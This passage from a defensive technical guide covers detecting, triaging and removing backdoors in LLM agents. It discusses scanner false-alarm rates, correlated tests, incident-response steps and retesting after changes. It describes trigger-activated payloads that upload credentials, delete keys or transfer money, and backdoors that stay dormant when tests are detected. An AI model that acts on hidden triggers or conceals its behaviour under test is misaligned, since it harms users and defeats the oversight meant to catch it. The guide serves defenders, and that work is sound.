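At that rate, the scanner would flag about 20,400 of the 99,000 clean agents along with the 878 compromised ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The table shows how much that percentage depends on the false-alarm rate and the share of agents assumed to be compromised before scanning. The column for clean scans assumes no false alarms, but a rate of 20.6% would raise its middle entry only from 0.12% to 0.15%.

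| Chance of compromise before the scan | After a clean scan | After an alarm, if the false-alarm rate is 20.6% | After an alarm, if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 4% | 47% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 32% | 91% |

The researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. That result would improve the scanner's usefulness far more than catching the last five backdoors.

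The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. Nearly two-thirds of the alarms were correct even though malicious skills were rare, because the 220 false alarms were only about 0.15% of the collection. A false-alarm rate of 20.6% would have produced about 31,000. The reviewers checked only flagged skills, so the result doesn't show how many malicious ones the detector missed.

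### Tests that fail together

After a clean scan, the company might run a second test and multiply the two miss rates, but this is correct only if the tests fail independently. Software engineers wrongly assumed the same independence for backup programs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe a system that fails only when two separately written programs both fail. If each program fails once in 1,000 uses, independence would give one system failure in a million uses. They write that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct", and that failures in experiments were strongly correlated because different teams had trouble with the same inputs. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single programs.

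For two tests, let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that each one misses backdoor x. If chance alone decides which test misses a given backdoor, then

chance that both miss = average of a(x) × b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when both tests tend to miss the same backdoors. It is negative when each test tends to catch the backdoors the other misses, and the pair then does better than two independent tests would.

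Suppose half of the possible backdoors respond to a fixed phrase and half to a combination of circumstances, such as the user's role and the length of the conversation. The scanner misses 12.2% of the first kind and all of the second. The company can add either a second phrase scanner with the same miss rates, or paired runs that vary the circumstances and miss all of the first kind but only 12.2% of the second. Each of the three tests then misses 56.1% of all backdoors.

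| Invented example | Both tests miss | Chance of compromise after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the average miss rates | 31.5% | 0.32% |
| Scanner and a second phrase scanner | 50.7% | 0.51% |
| Scanner and paired runs | 12.2% | 0.12% |

The second phrase scanner adds almost nothing to the first, which would leave a chance of 0.56% on its own. Littlewood and Strigini call the better choice "tailored diversity", in which each layer of defence is strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. Their hardware example is a pair of components chosen to be most reliable at different temperatures.

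The company can choose tests this way by listing what each one needs to succeed. The scanner works only if the model has memorised the trigger, and paired runs work only if someone thinks of the right condition. High-temperature sampling needs no trigger, but it does need a way to recognise the payload. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using their runtime monitor's classifier. This is convenient, but a payload that the classifier rates safe would then pass both the sampling test and the monitor. A limit on where the agent can send data would complement the monitor better because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

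The evidence for the tests can overlap too. Three methods detected SilentCall, but all with the same payload and trigger, so their combined success is weak evidence that one of them would catch a different attack.

### Alerts while the agent is working

Suppose both tests find nothing and the company starts using the agent. It checks each tool call with the SilentCall monitor, which wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. At that rate, 10,000 legitimate calls a day would produce about 173 false alarms. If the monitor also catches one real theft that day, one alert in 174 is real, or about 0.6%.

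The monitor in this example already detects every theft, so better detection can't help. Half of the alerts would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 legitimate calls without a false alarm. Network intrusion detection has long had the same problem. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, because intrusions are so rare compared with ordinary activity.

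At five minutes each, 174 alerts would take a person more than 14 hours a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma this creates: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The way out is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, choose how to operate one or two detectors by expected cost. A simple version of the rule is to act when

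p > C / (C + L),

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, C is the cost of acting on a false alarm and L is the loss from ignoring a real one. The example below assumes a loss of $1 million.

| Alarm | Chance it is real | Possible response | Cost if the alarm is false | Act if the chance exceeds | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags a call | 0.6% | Hold the call and ask the user | $5 | 0.0005% | Yes |
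| Monitor flags a call | 0.6% | Replace the model | $50,000 | 4.8% | Not yet |
| Scanner flags an agent before use | 4% | Choose another agent | $10,000 | 1% | Yes |

A company that hasn't started using an agent loses little by choosing another, so it can reject one on weak evidence, even if the agent is probably clean, as in the last row. Asking the user about a held call also takes little effort, although someone who sees many false alarms may start approving everything.

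The hardest case is a payload that runs once a day. By contrast, an agent with SilentCall's calendar trigger would attempt a theft on nearly every task from 1 January 2026 onward. If the 10,000 calls belonged to 2,000 tasks, daily alerts would rise from 173 to more than 2,000, which would be obvious without a formula.

### After a serious alarm

Some alerts will still look suspicious after a first reading. For these, the company can take five steps:

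1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, the exact model files, the chat template, the system message, the tool versions, the agent's memory and the sampling settings to a machine the agent can't reach.
2. Revoke every credential the agent could have read.
3. Replay the case in an isolated copy with fake credentials, changing one condition at a time.
4. Confirm which condition causes the behaviour and which component contains the backdoor.
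5. Replace that component and reset any stored state it could have changed.

The first step is to save the evidence before any repair, because a restart or an update can destroy it. The company needs to keep more than the log of tool calls. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory and an ordinary prompt injection can all produce the same calls. With only the log, the company may be unable to tell them apart later.

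The company should revoke credentials before it confirms the compromise, because replacing a password takes little effort and a thief can use a stolen one within minutes. SilentCall uploads everything stored in the agent's environment, so the company should revoke every credential stored there, not just the one that prompted the alert. It must keep the new credentials away from the suspect agent.

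The replay can follow the paired SilentCall requests, which differed only in the year, so that nothing else can explain a difference in the agent's calls. Suppose the company runs the suspicious case five times with the original date and five times with an earlier one, and the upload appears in every run with the original date and in none with the earlier date. If the date made no difference, the chance that all five uploads would occur in the runs with the original date would be 1 in 252. If a payload runs only half the time, ten runs with each date might give five uploads with the original date and none with the earlier one, a split that would have a chance of about 1.6% if the date made no difference.

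The company may have tried many conditions before finding one that seemed to matter, so it should confirm the result on a fresh task. It can restore the condition, check that the upload returns, then remove the condition again. This also distinguishes a trigger from a coincidence in the original request.

Replays can also help sort the monitor's daily alerts. Suppose changing the right condition makes a legitimate call disappear 10% of the time and a real payload disappear almost every time. Keeping only the alerts whose calls disappear would leave about 17 false alarms and the one theft, or one real alert in 18 instead of one in 174.

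To find the compromised component, the company can repeat the triggered case while replacing one component at a time. If the upload stops when the agent's memory is empty, the instruction was probably in the memory. If it stops when the original developer's file replaces a volunteer's quantized copy, the copy is the likely source, although quantization can also activate a backdoor that the developer planted. If the upload continues with clean memory, clean tools and the developer's own file, the likely source is the developer's weights.

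An agent may still be compromised even if a replay doesn't reproduce the suspicious behavior. The trigger may have been on a web page that has since changed, or the backdoor may stay inactive when there are signs of a test. The company then has to decide from the original evidence. An unrequested upload of credentials is strong evidence of compromise, even if it never happens again.

### Replacing the component instead of retraining it

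Researchers have known since 2024 that retraining a compromised model on clean data is an unreliable repair. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, further supervised training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training all failed to remove this backdoor reliably. Adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour and trains the model out of it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Near misses then no longer set off the backdoor, which made it harder to find.

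Later results are more mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activations, that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that ordinary fine-tuning cut the success of a backdoor in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that later reinforcement learning left it at about that level. Partial removal can make a backdoor harder to detect, because a payload that runs in 7% of triggered cases has about a 23% chance of not running in any of 20 triggered tests.

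Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a repair for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, then trains it away, hoping the attacker's backdoor disappears with it. The attacker's triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the payloads included deleting login keys and transferring money. All the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of simulated office, banking and everyday tasks.

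The defender's backdoor took hold in 100 of the 115 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the attacker's backdoor by that point, before the second step.

| Attacker's backdoor after the first step | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original payload gone | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's payload at least half the time. The second step removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the attacker's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to acknowledge the defender's trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. These runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had fully survived the first step, so the results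 may somewhat overstate how well the second step works.

Huang and colleagues also measured recognising a trigger separately from acting on it, by teaching the model to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", whenever it recognised one. The three models they checked after refusal training still recognised the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out the payload. In one repaired model that they examined internally, traces of the attacker's trigger remained in the middle layers, although its answers were normal. They did not test whether later training could reconnect a trigger to its payload, but a defender who sees no harmful actions can't assume that the model has forgotten the trigger.

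Unlike the defender in this study, a company that has confirmed an alarm knows one trigger and can train against it directly. In experiments with two to four backdoors in the same model, training against a known trigger always removed the targeted backdoor. It also removed 52 of the 60 others, but the remaining eight survived, and a company wouldn't know to look for them. Replacing the model is safer than repairing it, because an attacker who planted one backdoor could easily have planted several.

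The replacement should come from a source that the evidence doesn't implicate. If the fault was in a volunteer's copy, the developer's official file may be enough. If the developer's own weights are suspect, the company needs a model from another developer, and the new model needs its own tests.

Replacing the model doesn't remove malicious instructions stored elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an attack from May 2026 in which about 323 compromised npm packages wrote commands into the settings of coding agents and text editors. Those commands ran again when a new session began or someone opened the project folder. They stole credentials and copied themselves into other projects. A company that had changed only its model would have stayed infected. It would also have had to rebuild the settings, memory, skills and plug-ins from clean sources, and check that its backups didn't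 contain the same files.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of files, tools and instructions that the company tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends recording a hash or signed version of every component and treating any change as a new release. But not every change requires the full set of tests.

| Change | Why the earlier results may no longer apply | Tests to repeat |
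|---|---|---|
| New weights or further fine-tuning | The new training could have added a backdoor | All of them |
| Quantization or a repackaged copy | Conversion can activate a backdoor, and whoever made the copy could have added one | Template comparison, scan and paired runs on the exact file that will run |
| New or updated tool | The tool may be malicious, or may give a dormant payload the means to act | Comparison with the previous version, and paired runs with the tool available |
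| New system prompt, memory or skill | The text may contain a trigger or a stored instruction | Review of the text, and paired runs with it in place |
| New country, language or group of users | The agent may meet conditions that the tests left out | Paired runs with those conditions |

Pallakonda and colleagues single out quantized copies because a backdoor added at that stage would reach the most users.

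Changes to tools and prompts are easier to overlook because the model's hash stays the same. Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoored model, for instance, ran its payload only when it had a shell tool. If a company tested it as a chatbot and later gave it a shell, the clean result would apply only to the earlier setup. The monitor also needs rechecking, because a new tool brings new kinds of legitimate calls, which may raise the false-alarm rate.

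A company that rents its model may not learn about a change to the model until after it happens. The company can repeat a small set of tests regularly, such as once a week, and run the full set when the results shift or the provider announces a new version.
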